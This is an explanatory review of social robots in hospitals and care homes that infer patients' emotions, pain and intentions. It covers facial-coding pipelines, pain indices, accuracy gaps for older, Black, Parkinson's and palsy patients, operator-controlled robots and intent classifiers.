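# Social robots that read patients' emotions and intentions: failures, consequences and human oversight

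## Which robots these are and what they are asked to judge

A social robot is a robot that works mainly by interacting with people, through speech, gesture and expression. For more than a decade, hospitals and care homes have tried such robots as company for patients, as exercise leaders, as partners in memory games for people with dementia and as a distraction for children before a procedure. Researchers call a robot socially assistive when it helps its user through interaction rather than physical work. *Application of Social Robots in Healthcare* (Ragno, Borboni and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition of social robots by Bartneck and Forlizzi that also requires the robot to follow the norms of behaviour that the people around it expect. To follow these norms, the robot has to judge patients' emotions. For example, it needs to estimate whether a child is happy or sad in order to laugh or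 look sad with them.

Emotion inference means estimating a person's emotional state from face, voice, posture, words or body signals. Intent inference means estimating what the person wants or is about to do. A prognosis forecasts how a patient's condition will develop, whereas a diagnosis names the current condition. Emotion inference, intent inference and prognosis can form a chain. Software turns a signal from a camera or microphone into a reading such as "sad" or "in pain", and the reading suggests a need. The need or the reading itself then goes into the patient's record or somebody's forecast, and a robot or a member of staff acts on it.

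### A quiet patient after surgery

For example, a robot might roll up to the bed of an 80-year-old woman on the evening after her hip operation. She is lying still with her eyes half closed. The robot asks how she is, and after a pause she answers "fine". The software has to judge her state from a few seconds of video, in which her face barely moves, and one flat word. Its output might be "calm", "low mood" or a number for valence, meaning how positive or negative her state is.

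At least four conditions fit the signal. She may be calm and need sleep. She may be holding still because moving hurts, and need pain relief. She may be depressed and need company and perhaps a referral. Or she may have delirium and need a doctor tonight. Delirium is a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness that is common in older people after surgery, and its quiet form looks a lot like rest.

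Suppose the software outputs "calm". The inferred need is then rest, and the action is to leave the patient alone. The entry for the night shift reads "calm, reports feeling fine", which gives the surgeon who opens the record the next morning one more reason to expect a smooth recovery. Each step after the first is reasonable given the one before it, but the surgeon sees neither the video nor the other three explanations. A nurse at the bedside faces the same ambiguity but can ask the patient what day it is, or remember how she was at noon.

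### How to score a reading

If a robot's task is to flag delirium, its sensitivity is the share of delirious patients that it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without delirium that it leaves unflagged. Designers can usually raise one if they accept a lower value for the other. For example, a robot that flagged every patient would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

Neither figure is the probability that a flagged patient is delirious, which is what a nurse needs to know when an alert arrives. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It depends on how common delirium is on the ward as well as on the robot's accuracy. Where delirium is rare, most alerts can be false even with a good detector, because errors among the many patients without delirium can outnumber the correct alerts.

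Any forecast given as a probability needs to be well calibrated. If a system is well calibrated, about 70 in 100 of the patients to whom it assigns a 70% chance of delirium turn out to have it. Calibration is not enough, though, because a system that assigned every patient the ward's average rate of delirium would be well calibrated but could not distinguish patients who have it from those who don't.

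All of these measures require a ground truth, the answer researchers treat as correct when they score a reading. For pain they usually use the patient's own report, and for delirium a clinician's examination. For emotions, it is much less clear what should count as the correct answer.

### The machines

Two humanoids, Pepper and NAO, appear most often in the research. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults*, found 59 studies that used 25 different robots, with Pepper in 15 studies and NAO in nine. SoftBank Robotics makes both. NAO dates from 2008, stands 58 centimetres tall and can walk, while Pepper, from 2014, is about twice that height, according to ICT&health's *Empathic robots reshape patient care and support* (2026). Pepper has a touchscreen on its chest and software that analyses facial expression and tone of voice. *Humanoid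 robots for psychological assessment in mild cognitive impairment* describes it as the first robot able to identify basic human emotions, although the emotion it identifies may be wrong.

There are also small tabletop robots, such as Blossom, which researchers have used to give older people cognitive tasks. Robots shaped like pets work more by touch than by talk. The trial evidence for one of them, a furry robotic seal called PARO, is unusually good for this field. *Development of Mind–Body Interventions for the Emergency Department* cites a 2023 meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials, with 1,461 participants, that found a moderate reduction in medication use and small reductions in anxiety, agitation and depression among older adults with dementia. These outcomes measure the seal's effect on patients, not whether a robot can tell how a patient feels. The robot dog aibo and the dinosaur PLEO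 have a similar job on children's wards. *Can social robots improve the hospital experience of children?* presents such robots as aids that staff supervise and does not claim that they are therapists in their own right.

The evidence for the humanoids is weaker. Only four of the 59 studies that Cui and colleagues collected were randomised controlled trials, and 34 had 25 participants or fewer. Of the 55 that gave a duration, 30 lasted a week or less, which is little time to learn whether a robot would detect that a patient was getting worse.

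### Who is doing the judging

When Pepper encourages a patient, a therapist may be controlling it. *Humanoid robots for psychological assessment in mild cognitive impairment* describes a set-up in which the therapist controls the robot's movements and voice from an app. Researchers call a set-up "Wizard of Oz" when the operator is out of sight and the robot appears to act by itself. The hidden operator may handle some or all of the robot's seeing, hearing, speaking and moving (Maure and Bruno, 2025, *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*). Researchers still often steer a social robot's navigation and dialogue by hand (Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues, 2024, *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare*).

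Good reasons for having a person control the robot include safety in critical tasks and clear responsibility when something goes wrong. Maure and Bruno collect the objections that the patient is really interacting with another human through a machine, and that the method requires the operator to deceive the patient. Operator control also makes it harder to evaluate emotion inference, because if the operator hears the sadness in a voice and picks the reply, a successful session is evidence about the operator rather than the robot.

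Many arrangements fall between full human control and full autonomy. In supervised autonomy, for example, the robot proposes or takes actions while a person can approve, correct or stop them. Maure and Bruno record separately who handles vision, hearing and touch, and who decides on speech, movement and facial expression, instead of giving the whole robot a single grade. They count a sense as handled by a human if the robot depends even partly on a person for it.

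Robin is a child-sized robot with a cartoon face that the Californian company Expper Technologies supplies to children's wards and nursing homes. In September 2025, *Hospitals are leaning on an AI-powered therapy robot* (Golden, 2025) described Robin as about 30% autonomous, with remote operators controlling the rest. Eleven months later, *How Robin, the robotic companion, keeps patients calm during hospital visits* (Wessling, 2026) quoted a company co-founder as saying that AI can handle everything "in most situations", with operators as backup for anything outside its scope. The software may have improved a great deal, or the two sources may be counting different things. Robin's face mirrors the mood of the person it is talking with, but neither description shows whether software or an operator decides that a child is sad.

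### Five roles for foundation models

Most of the recent change in these robots comes from foundation models. These are large models, such as language models, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) sorts the care robots that use these models into five roles.

| Role | What the model does | How far the robot acts alone |
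|---|---|---|
| Conversation support | Talks freely, for company, reminiscence and emotional expression | Far in speech, very little in physical action |
| Structured coaching | Leads well-being coaching, storytelling or mental exercises | Within a set protocol |
| Cognitive assessment | Gives cognitive tasks, or estimates screening scores from conversation | Only in administering the particular task |
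| Workflow mediation | Turns what patients say into summaries for clinicians | A person reviews the output |
| Physical assistance | Interprets spoken commands for feeding, rehabilitation and similar tasks | Within a narrow range of movements |

Conversation is the most common of these. Some systems track the patient's face or the sentiment of the patient's words, but Qiu and colleagues found that developers use such cues mainly to enrich the model's prompt, personalise a reply or manage the flow of talk. In such a system, a misread face spoils only the robot's next sentence. In assessment and workflow mediation, by contrast, the output is meant for a clinician to read. For example, Numao and Kawamura used four language-model agents to estimate scores on the HDS-R, a Japanese dementia screening test, from everyday conversation. Yang and colleagues built a voice assistant that collects symptom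 reports from older adults and summarises them for clinicians.

Qiu and colleagues see little evidence so far of clinical benefit. The studies mostly measured whether people found the robot usable, stayed engaged and took part, and seldom whether their illness or independence changed. For example, Blavette and colleagues refined a robot in a geriatric day-care unit and added a language model, and its usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100. The scores do not show whether any patient fared better, and many studies in this field could not answer that question because they had no comparison with a scripted robot or a human doing the same task. Several also tested the robot on stand-ins, such as healthy adults, instead of the patients it was meant for.

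Studies report failures even less well. In a perspective article (an argued survey), Qiu and colleagues write that few studies give the rate of failures and near misses, the frequency of escalation (the robot handing a situation to a member of staff), or the criteria on which a caregiver or clinician should step in. "Few" is their judgement, not a count. They praise Browne and colleagues in particular for disclosing that 47% of the user intents in their robot's logs ended in a fallback, the safe default response for when a robot is unsure what someone said or meant. Other teams rarely publish this figure, so it would be unfair to hold it against that one robot.

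### In use, on trial, proposed

As of August 2026, Robin was in regular use in around 30 hospitals, dental clinics and adult care facilities, and Wessling reports that about ten more deployments were being planned. The robot is used to comfort and distract patients. In 2025 the company's chief executive told Golden that he also planned for it to measure vital signs, check how patients were doing and send the results to the medical team.

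Alter-Ego is a two-wheeled humanoid robot, 1.2 metres tall, developed by the Italian Institute of Technology and the University of Pisa. The Maugeri hospital in Milan is testing it on a ward for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. For some tasks, a clinician with a headset and joystick sees through the robot's cameras and speaks with its voice. For others, such as guiding patients around the building, the robot is meant to work alone. In June 2026, The Star's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) described a patient entering his pain level on the robot's chest screen, which sent it straight to the nurses. An operator was still controlling the robot remotely, and autonomous work was due to start in July. In August, Sky TG24's *I robot in corsia* (2026) still described the clinical trial as just starting.

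The pain score involves no inference, since the patient supplies it. The trial's registration, reproduced on the website Syfrah, also lists an exploratory function that does involve inference, using speech recognition to detect words such as "pain", "help" and "thirst" and alert staff. ALS often slurs speech, which makes such words harder to recognize, but the trial's main outcomes are usability, workload, user satisfaction and adverse events, and do not include the function's sensitivity. According to the registration, the robot is not legally a medical device because it performs no diagnostic or therapeutic function.

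Alameda-Pineda and colleagues tested a more ambitious system, a 1.65-metre humanoid called ARI, with more than 60 patients and companions at a geriatric day hospital in Paris in 2023 and early 2024. They had built one module that classes a face as positive or negative and another that picks out emotions such as happiness, anger and sadness from the voice, but they did not use either with patients. They explain that the recordings used to train such modules differ substantially from what a robot encounters in a hospital, and that labelled hospital data are costly to collect. Their study excluded people with delirium, and the Milan trial excludes people with moderate to severe cognitive impairment, so neither will show how a robot performs with the patients who are hardest to read.

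Other uses are only proposals. In *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care*, staff and family members considered emotion recognition essential and wanted the robot to alert staff. The professionals disagreed on whether it should ever intervene by itself, and one feared that it would make residents who need a person close by more tense. *Development of Mind–Body Interventions for the Emergency Department* suggests robotic pets to comfort people with acute delirium, not to detect the delirium.

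None of these robots issues a prognosis. Cui and colleagues list sixteen functions of humanoid robots in the care of older adults, with health monitoring appearing in four studies and forecasting in none. The robots contribute indirectly at most, in that a clinician judging how a patient will fare may consider a pain score, symptom summary or estimated screening result from a robot. Pepper comes closest to forecasting in the work on mild cognitive impairment, where its software records patients' answers and cognitive performance for use in prediction, but the researchers largely leave prediction to future work. On the published evidence, using a robot's reading of a patient's face or voice to change a prognosis is still a design idea.

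## How a robot reads emotion, and which patients it misreads

Most software that reads emotion from a face works in steps. It finds the face in a video frame, marks the positions of the eyes, brows, nose and mouth, estimates which muscles have moved, matches the pattern to an emotion, and expresses the result as a number. An error at any step affects all later steps, and the final number doesn't show where the error arose.

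### From a video frame to a score

The program first looks for a face in each frame and crops the image around it, and the width of that crop can affect how accurately it reads emotion. In *Faces or Models*, Wang (2026) tested five openly available emotion-reading models. Three had been trained on tightly cropped pictures, and their accuracy on young adults fell by 26 to 44 percentage points when the crop included a wider margin around the face.

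Next, the program places landmarks, points that trace the eyes, brows, nose and mouth. Some tools use 68 landmarks and others several hundred, according to Müller, Pfister and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Facial Palsy Treatment*. OpenFace, a free toolkit that many researchers use, also estimates head position and gaze direction.

The program then estimates action units (AUs), which are coded movements of single muscles or small groups of muscles. Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the code, the Facial Action Coding System, in 1978. AU4, for example, is a lowered brow, and AU12 is a pull on the corners of the lips. Coders give most units an intensity from 0 to 5. According to Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, a coder needs about 100 hours of training and about 100 minutes to code each minute of video,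 which makes human coding impractical on a ward. Software is much faster, but it infers the units from how the face looks instead of measuring muscles. OpenFace does this one frame at a time, so its output can reflect the permanent shape of a face as well as a movement, as Miyayama, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults*.

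A classifier turns the units into an emotion. According to Müller and colleagues, FaceReader, a commercial program from the Dutch company Noldus, classifies raised cheeks (AU6) together with pulled lip corners (AU12) as happiness. Many newer programs skip the units and use a neural network that learns its own visual features from thousands of labelled photographs. The network's last layer converts these features into a label. People assign the training labels by looking at the photographs. In RAF-DB, a standard collection of photographs from the internet, about 40 annotators judged each picture. A network that scores well on such a collection has learned to predict the emotion onlookers would see in a face, which may differ from what the person felt.

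Some programs finally reduce the emotions to one number for valence. *Effectiveness of Socially Assistive Robots in Promoting Positive Emotional Responses* (2026), a study from a children's ward in Taiwan, gives FaceReader's formula:

valence = happy − max(sad, angry, fear, disgust)

Suppose the software gives a face 0.10 for happy, 0.35 for sad, 0.30 for angry, 0.05 for fear and 0.02 for disgust. Valence is the happy score minus the highest score among the four negative emotions, so here it is 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25. It would still be −0.25 if the anger score were zero. The formula has no term for pain, so a grimace lowers valence only to the extent that it resembles sadness, anger, fear or disgust. A nurse who sees −0.25 cannot tell which of these produced it.

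### A separate formula for pain

Researchers who want to read pain from a face often use the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index (PSPI), which adds up action units. Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAIN*, give it as:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU4 lowers the brow, AU6 raises the cheeks, AU7 tightens the eyelids, AU9 wrinkles the nose and AU10 raises the upper lip. Each gets a score from 0 to 5. AU43, closed eyes, gets 0 or 1. The index is the sum of AU4, the higher of AU6 and AU7, the higher of AU9 and AU10, and AU43, so it runs from 0 to 16. A patient who scores 3 for the brow, 1 for the cheeks, 2 for the eyelids, 0 for the nose, 2 for the upper lip and 1 for closed eyes would get 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8.

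Good evidence supports the choice of units. Prkachin and Hammal cite a systematic review of 37 studies in which this small set of movements, together with an open mouth, reliably distinguished people in pain from people without pain, whether or not they had a cognitive impairment. It is harder to distinguish pain from other things that move the same muscles. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett notes on her website that a knitted brow may come from anger, thought or bright light.

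For example, a man who is not in pain might lower his brows (3 points) and tighten his eyelids (2 points) to read small print on a robot's chest screen, which gives him a PSPI of 5. Taati and colleagues calculated the index for thousands of computer-generated faces and got averages of 2.9 for neutral faces, 4.3 for faces that were talking or laughing, and 6.7 for faces in pain. A score of 5 is hard to interpret because it falls between the last two averages. The index also gives a patient who lies still with her eyes closed one point for her eyes, whether she is asleep or holding still because moving hurts.

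### Voice, body signals and words

A robot can also read emotion from a patient's voice. The software typically measures pitch, loudness, pace and pauses, and a classifier matches the pattern to an emotion, much as it does for a face. Illness can change these features without changing the patient's mood, for instance by causing shortness of breath or a sore throat. The recordings used to train the software can also be unsuitable, which is why the team behind ARI did not use the robot's voice module with patients.

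Heart rate, pulse and skin conductance are harder to hide than a facial expression, but less specific. Prkachin and Hammal explain that these measures reflect bodily arousal, which both pain and fear raise. They sometimes react too strongly and sometimes too weakly to distinguish between levels of pain. They also usually require a sensor on the patient's body.

Language software detects emotion from the words themselves, either by checking them against a list of emotional terms or by using a language model. If a patient only answers "fine", the software has little to analyze.

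Developers often combine several of these signals, hoping that one will correct another. *Artificial intelligence strategies for emotion recognition in cancer pain research*, by Cascella, Zarrella and colleagues, lists handling missing or degraded signals among the unsolved problems of such systems. Combining signals also helps less when they fail for the same reason. An exhausted patient may have a still face, speak in a flat voice and say little, and a robot could read all three as signs of low mood.

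### Models that read the whole scene

A vision-language model is a foundation model that takes in images as well as text, and it can skip the steps described so far. A developer gives it a video clip and asks what the person is expressing, and it produces a written answer that can take into account posture, nearby objects and what has just happened. This context gives it some chance of interpreting a frown over a difficult task as concentration rather than anger.

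Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, tested this idea at Monash University in Melbourne. They used 36 videos of a robot handing objects to people and taking objects from them as they built and painted a wooden bird feeder. Sixty online annotators each watched three videos and described, in a sentence or two, the emotions the person was expressing. The researchers then ran the videos through two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and an older type of system that combined DeepFace, a program that labels facial expressions, with a program that lists the objects in view.

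To compare the answers, the researchers converted each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The descriptions from Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average similarity of 0.860 to the annotators' descriptions, compared with 0.771 for the older system.

These figures are not percentages of correct answers. DeepFace's one-word label alone scored 0.799, which suggests that almost any plausible answer scores fairly high. Gemini also had an advantage because it wrote sentences, as the annotators did, while the older system produced lists such as "neutral person, scissors, chair". To remove this advantage, Hong and colleagues made Gemini choose one of seven emotion labels and name up to four people or objects. Its score fell to 0.810, still clearly above the older system's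 0.771. With the emotion label alone, Gemini scored 0.808 and DeepFace 0.799, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.180). Gemini was better at describing the scene as an onlooker would, but the study gives little evidence that it was better at naming the emotion.

The researchers also compared how positive the wording was. The older system's output was more negative than the annotators' descriptions by an average of 0.432, which is consistent with such systems mistaking concentration for anger. Gemini 2.5 Flash's output was more positive than the annotators' descriptions by 0.583, a larger difference than the older system's. Hong and colleagues still take this as better agreement, because the annotators' descriptions were themselves neutral to positive. In a hospital, a positive bias could be more dangerous than a negative one, because it makes a patient in trouble look content.

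These results measure agreement with onlookers. In a second study, Hong and colleagues instead asked people about their own feelings. A service robot brought 40 volunteers the materials for a bag of sweets and, by design, sometimes stopped too far away. It then apologised, either in fixed words or in words that Gemini adapted to the emotion it detected. The volunteers wrote down how they felt after each delivery attempt, and Gemini's descriptions of their emotions had an average similarity of only 0.693 to these reports.

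The researchers think the main reason for the drop is that a camera records how people look, not how they feel. They also point out that the task was different and that people may have misremembered their reactions. They did not have annotators describe the second set of videos, so the study cannot show whether a human onlooker would have done better.

Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted apology. Gemini's readings matched the reported feelings of these 31 only slightly better (0.697) than those of the other nine (0.678), and the difference was not significant. People can evidently like a robot's response to their feelings even if it has misjudged them, so patient satisfaction is weak evidence that a robot reads patients correctly. The study took place in a laboratory with students, university staff and members of the public, and the most serious failure they experienced was a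 late delivery of sweets.

### Less pain but no happier faces

A similar disagreement between face and self-report appeared on the ward in Taiwan. *Effectiveness of Socially Assistive Robots in Promoting Positive Emotional Responses* covers children aged 4 to 12 whose tonsils or adenoids had been removed 6 to 24 hours earlier. In a session of about 17 minutes, a robot chatted with each child, stood by during an educational video, asked questions about it, gave encouragement and handed out a "Hero Sticker". A hidden operator controlled the robot's speech and facial expressions, so the study did not test whether the robot could respond to emotion by itself. FaceReader analysed the recordings afterwards.

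The 37 children in the pain analysis rated their pain on a scale of faces from 0 to 10. The median fell from 6 before the session to 4 after it. A researcher's ratings of the children's behaviour also fell, from a median of 3 to 1. Yet the average valence FaceReader calculated for 35 of the children was negative throughout: −0.14 during the opening chat, −0.24 during the video and −0.15 during the questions. The differences between the phases were not statistically significant.

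Both measurements may have been right. A child can hurt less and still be unhappy in a strange bed, and some caregivers said that their normally cheerful children had become withdrawn after surgery. Alternatively, FaceReader may have misread the faces. The researchers suggest that a sore throat may have changed how the children moved their faces. Concentrating on the video could have had a similar effect, since valence was lowest while they watched it, but the study did not test this.

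The pain ratings may also have exaggerated the improvement. A child who has just received a sticker from a friendly robot may want to give a positive answer, and the researcher who rated behaviour knew that the session had taken place. Nobody asked the children about their emotions, so there is nothing to check the valence scores against.

Every child in the study got the robot. Without a comparison group, the researchers could not separate its effect from that of ordinary recovery, other care or 17 minutes of attention. To limit the effect of painkillers, they scheduled each session at least three hours after the last dose of paracetamol and at least an hour before the next. This makes a sudden effect of medication less likely but does not rule out the other explanations.

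The sample also favoured children whose faces were easier to analyse. The researchers excluded children with extensive facial wounds or dressings, and they dropped two more from the analysis because fewer than half of their video frames were usable. Among the remaining children, FaceReader could analyse 83% of frames on average. A robot on an ordinary ward would also have to read children like those left out, and a child may turn away from the camera because of pain.

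### Older faces and dementia

In Wang's tests, the five models classified photographs of 171 adults who had posed six expressions in a studio. All five were less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. Human raters were also less accurate on the older faces, by 8.6 points, so part of the difficulty lies in the faces themselves. Much of the rest depends on the models. The type of error varied with whether a model was trained on RAF-DB or on AffectNet, another collection of internet photographs.

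| Expression | AffectNet models | RAF-DB models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

The figures are changes in accuracy from young to older faces, in percentage points, on a version of the test that left out "surprise" because the raters could not choose it. The AffectNet models mistook resting older faces for sad or angry ones 62% of the time, so they would often report distress in an elderly patient who was only resting. The RAF-DB models are more likely to overlook fear. The stated confidence of these models, which made up three of the five, was also less well calibrated on older faces, so a nurse could not rely on it to tell when a reading was uncertain.

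A small set of photographs of older people may be enough to reduce the problem. Wang refitted only the last layer of each network, using photographs of 36 people. Accuracy on older faces stayed 11 to 21 points below accuracy on younger faces when these people were young, but the gap shrank to about four points or less when they were older. So the networks could already represent older faces, and the fault lay in how the last layer used this information. However, Wang tested the refitted models only on posed photographs from the same studio collection, which are much easier to read than the faces of patients in bed.

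Dementia makes the problem more serious because many patients can no longer rate their own pain. Babak Taati's group in Toronto compared OpenFace with trained human coders and found that its precision for lowered brows was only 54%, meaning that nearly half of the lowered brows it reported were false alarms. *Classification of elderly pain severity from automated video clip facial action unit* (Gomutbutra, Kittisares and colleagues, 2022) cites this finding when discussing older people and people with dementia. In another study, of people under 30, the precision for the same movement was 98%. This movement accounts for up to 5 of the PSPI's 16 points.

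Taati's group has since worked on a model that compares a patient's face with a neutral picture of the same person, so that permanent wrinkles or a drooping eyelid count for less. Its training data include 48 nursing-home residents with severe dementia. In 2025 Taati and colleagues tested it on their generated faces using AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen face in pain higher than a randomly chosen face without pain. Guessing would give 0.5. The model reached 0.729 on young faces and 0.663 on old ones, so it still does worst on the age group the researchers designed it for. They were also evaluating it in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan, which should be more informative than testing it on generated pictures.

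Gomutbutra and colleagues tested OpenFace on 255 Thai patients with chronic pain, about a quarter of whom met the criteria for dementia. Their best model sorted pain into mild, moderate and severe with 58% accuracy. Scores from the PSPI formula had almost no correlation with the patients' own ratings (r = 0.12, not significant). Much of the research behind the formula used people who were moving a sore shoulder, whereas these patients had lived with pain for months. People in constant pain do not necessarily grimace during a ten-second recording.

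### When illness or injury changes the face

Parkinson's disease reduces both spontaneous and deliberate facial movement. *Automated Computer Vision Assessment of Hypomimia in Parkinson Disease* describes the resulting "mask-like" face and notes that people often mistake it for depression, although patients who are not depressed have it too. Software trained on people's labels could easily repeat this mistake. It could also mistake a patient in pain for a calm one because the patient's face moves so little. In some people at high risk of the disease, the loss of expression begins up to ten years before diagnosis, according to *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia*, so a robot cannot identify every such patient from the medical record.

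*Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* reports a direct test of emotion recognition in people with facial palsy, a weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles. Xu and colleagues used pictures of 45 patients showing six emotions. A standard network recognised the emotion 24% of the time, not much better than the 17% expected from guessing if all six were equally common. After training on palsy faces, it was right 67% of the time, with an accuracy of 72% for mild palsy and 62% for severe palsy.

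People also misread these patients. They tend to see negative emotion in a face with palsy even when the patient is smiling, as *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis* notes. Müller and colleagues found that studies of surgery for facial palsy use FaceReader and similar programs in place of a layperson's judgement. This use is reasonable because the aim is to measure how the face looks to others.

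Dressings, oxygen masks, glasses and beards hide parts of the face. Some newer networks reconstruct the hidden parts from the visible ones, and Cascella and colleagues report that this improves results on standard image collections. But when a patient's mouth is covered, the reconstructed mouth is a guess based on other people's faces.

Many autistic people show feelings less often or in ways that non-autistic people do not expect, even though their facial muscles work normally. If non-autistic annotators label the training pictures, the software is likely to repeat their mistakes. More pictures of autistic people would not solve this unless those people labelled their own pictures.

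### Skin colour and culture

Emotion-reading software sometimes fails to detect a face at all. Taati and colleagues ran FaceReader on 10,710 generated faces. When the faces showed pain, it failed to detect 29.9% of Black faces and 3.6% of White faces. Across all groups, it missed 12.4% of faces in pain but only 1.2% of neutral ones. It also missed more old faces than young ones, 6.8% against 1.2%. A monitoring system with this pattern would miss patients more often when they were in pain and needed help, and more often if they were Black or old. The rates on real wards may differ, because an image generator can exaggerate a grimace or render some groups less convincingly than others.

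Vision-language models usually find the face, but they may have other biases. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested several and found that, for more than 80% of negative personality traits, the models linked the trait more readily to people with the darkest skin than to people on average. Personality traits are not emotions, so this doesn't prove that the models would misread a Black patient's mood, but it is a good reason to test whether they do.

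Culture influences what people express. Gomutbutra and colleagues suggest that reserve about expressing pain may have contributed to their poor results in Thailand, though they did not measure reserve. Age may also matter, since older patients often play down or conceal their pain, according to *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025). The researchers in Taiwan used a version of FaceReader for East Asian faces. This version can adjust for differences in appearance, but it cannot detect an expression that the patient never made.

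### Whether faces show emotion at all

Better training data might eliminate the errors described so far. A more basic objection is that the face often doesn't show what a person feels. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence and finds that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the way people express an emotion varies widely with culture, situation and the individual, and the same facial movement can accompany several emotions or none. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* quotes the review's conclusion that it is "not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile".

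Barrett said in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35%, based on meta-analyses. At either rate, a program that looks for scowls would miss most anger.

A robot that reads scowls as anger could also raise many false alarms. Suppose people scowl 30% of the time when they are angry and 10% of the time otherwise, and a patient is angry 5% of the time. The patient then scowls while angry 1.5% of the time and while not angry 9.5% of the time, so only about 14% of the scowls mean anger. The 10% and the 5% are invented, but the result would be similar for any emotion that is rare and has a common facial sign.

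Studies with very different participants support the objection. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent facial expressions. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania see the supposedly universal emotions in faces.

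Researchers in affective computing, the field that builds emotion-reading software, have conceded part of this criticism. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) says the idea of a fixed link between emotions and facial expressions is discredited or in question. Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* directs the criticism at "context-ignorant" products, which infer feelings from surface cues alone. On this view, developers should give the software more information about the situation, as Hong and colleagues did.

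There is also evidence that faces carry more information than the usual six emotions capture. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to things they were shown, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between the emotions they experienced. This counts against the strongest form of the objection, that faces reveal nothing dependable about feelings. But a pattern found across tens of thousands of videos can still be too weak to classify one patient's emotion from a few seconds of film.

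Pain may be easier to detect than emotion, since the same few movements recur across studies. Cascella and colleagues cite a system that distinguished pain from no pain in cancer patients during clinical procedures with 94% accuracy. The poor results from Thailand do not necessarily contradict this, because a procedure causes sudden pain at a known moment and the system had only two possible outputs.

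Recent emotion studies mostly strengthen the case for caution. Classifiers can reach 96.8% accuracy on standard tests, but *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) points out that they learn extreme, stereotypical expressions that people rarely make in everyday life. *EmoNet-Face* (2025) reports models that agree closely with human annotators, but warns that no single expression signals an emotion in every person and context. Both are consistent with the Monash result, in which Gemini agreed more with onlookers than with the participants themselves.

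*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) compared facial readings with people's continuous ratings of comfort during the most critical situation in the experiment, when a pedestrian crossed in front of a briskly driven automated vehicle. For 15 of 24 participants, the software reported a neutral face throughout. The researchers checked the videos and found no visible reactions that the software had missed. A better classifier would not have helped with these participants, because their faces did not show what they felt. The same could be true of a patient who lies still after an operation, so a robot should not treat a neutral face as evidence that she is comfortable.

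## How a robot works out what a patient wants, and when it should ask

A robot can read a patient's emotion correctly and still not know what the patient wants. A frightened patient may want company, an explanation or a closed door. Software can infer the need by matching the patient's words to a fixed list of requests, calculating which need best explains the patient's behaviour, or leaving the interpretation to a language model. These methods nearly always produce a best guess, so the robot also needs a rule for when to act on the guess and when to ask.

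### Matching words to a list of requests

Intent classification starts by turning speech into text. A classifier then scores each intent by comparing the text with example sentences that developers have written for it. If the highest score is above a set threshold, the robot carries out the action linked to that intent. Otherwise it uses a fallback, such as "Sorry, could you say that again?" *Say What?*, a paper on training chatbots, gives the example of a hotel, where "How much does a room cost?" and "Tell me the hotel nightly rate" lead to the same intent. Such a system recognises only the intents its developers trained it on.

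People who talk to a robot rarely know which intents it can recognize. In *Reflective Dialogues with a Humanoid Robot Integrated with an LLM*, Browne and colleagues (2024) put a NAO robot in the homes of seven older adults in Japan for one to two weeks as a health coach. Its classifier could recognize 21 intents and had a low confidence threshold of 30%. In a test on the developers' own example sentences, the classifier had distinguished the intents with high confidence. But in the homes, 47% of the 1,057 logged intents went to the fallback because no intent scored above the threshold.

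When the system could not match a sentence to one of its 21 intents, it passed the sentence to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, which wrote a reply. One participant told the robot that too much golf had made their elbow hurt. Pain was not among the intents, so the language model replied, recommending rest and a visit to a health professional if the pain persisted. That advice was reasonable for someone at home, but on a ward the same design would answer a report of pain with advice instead of alerting a nurse. The developers had also instructed the model not to ask follow-up questions in these replies, so the robot could not ask what someone meant when its classifier was least sure.

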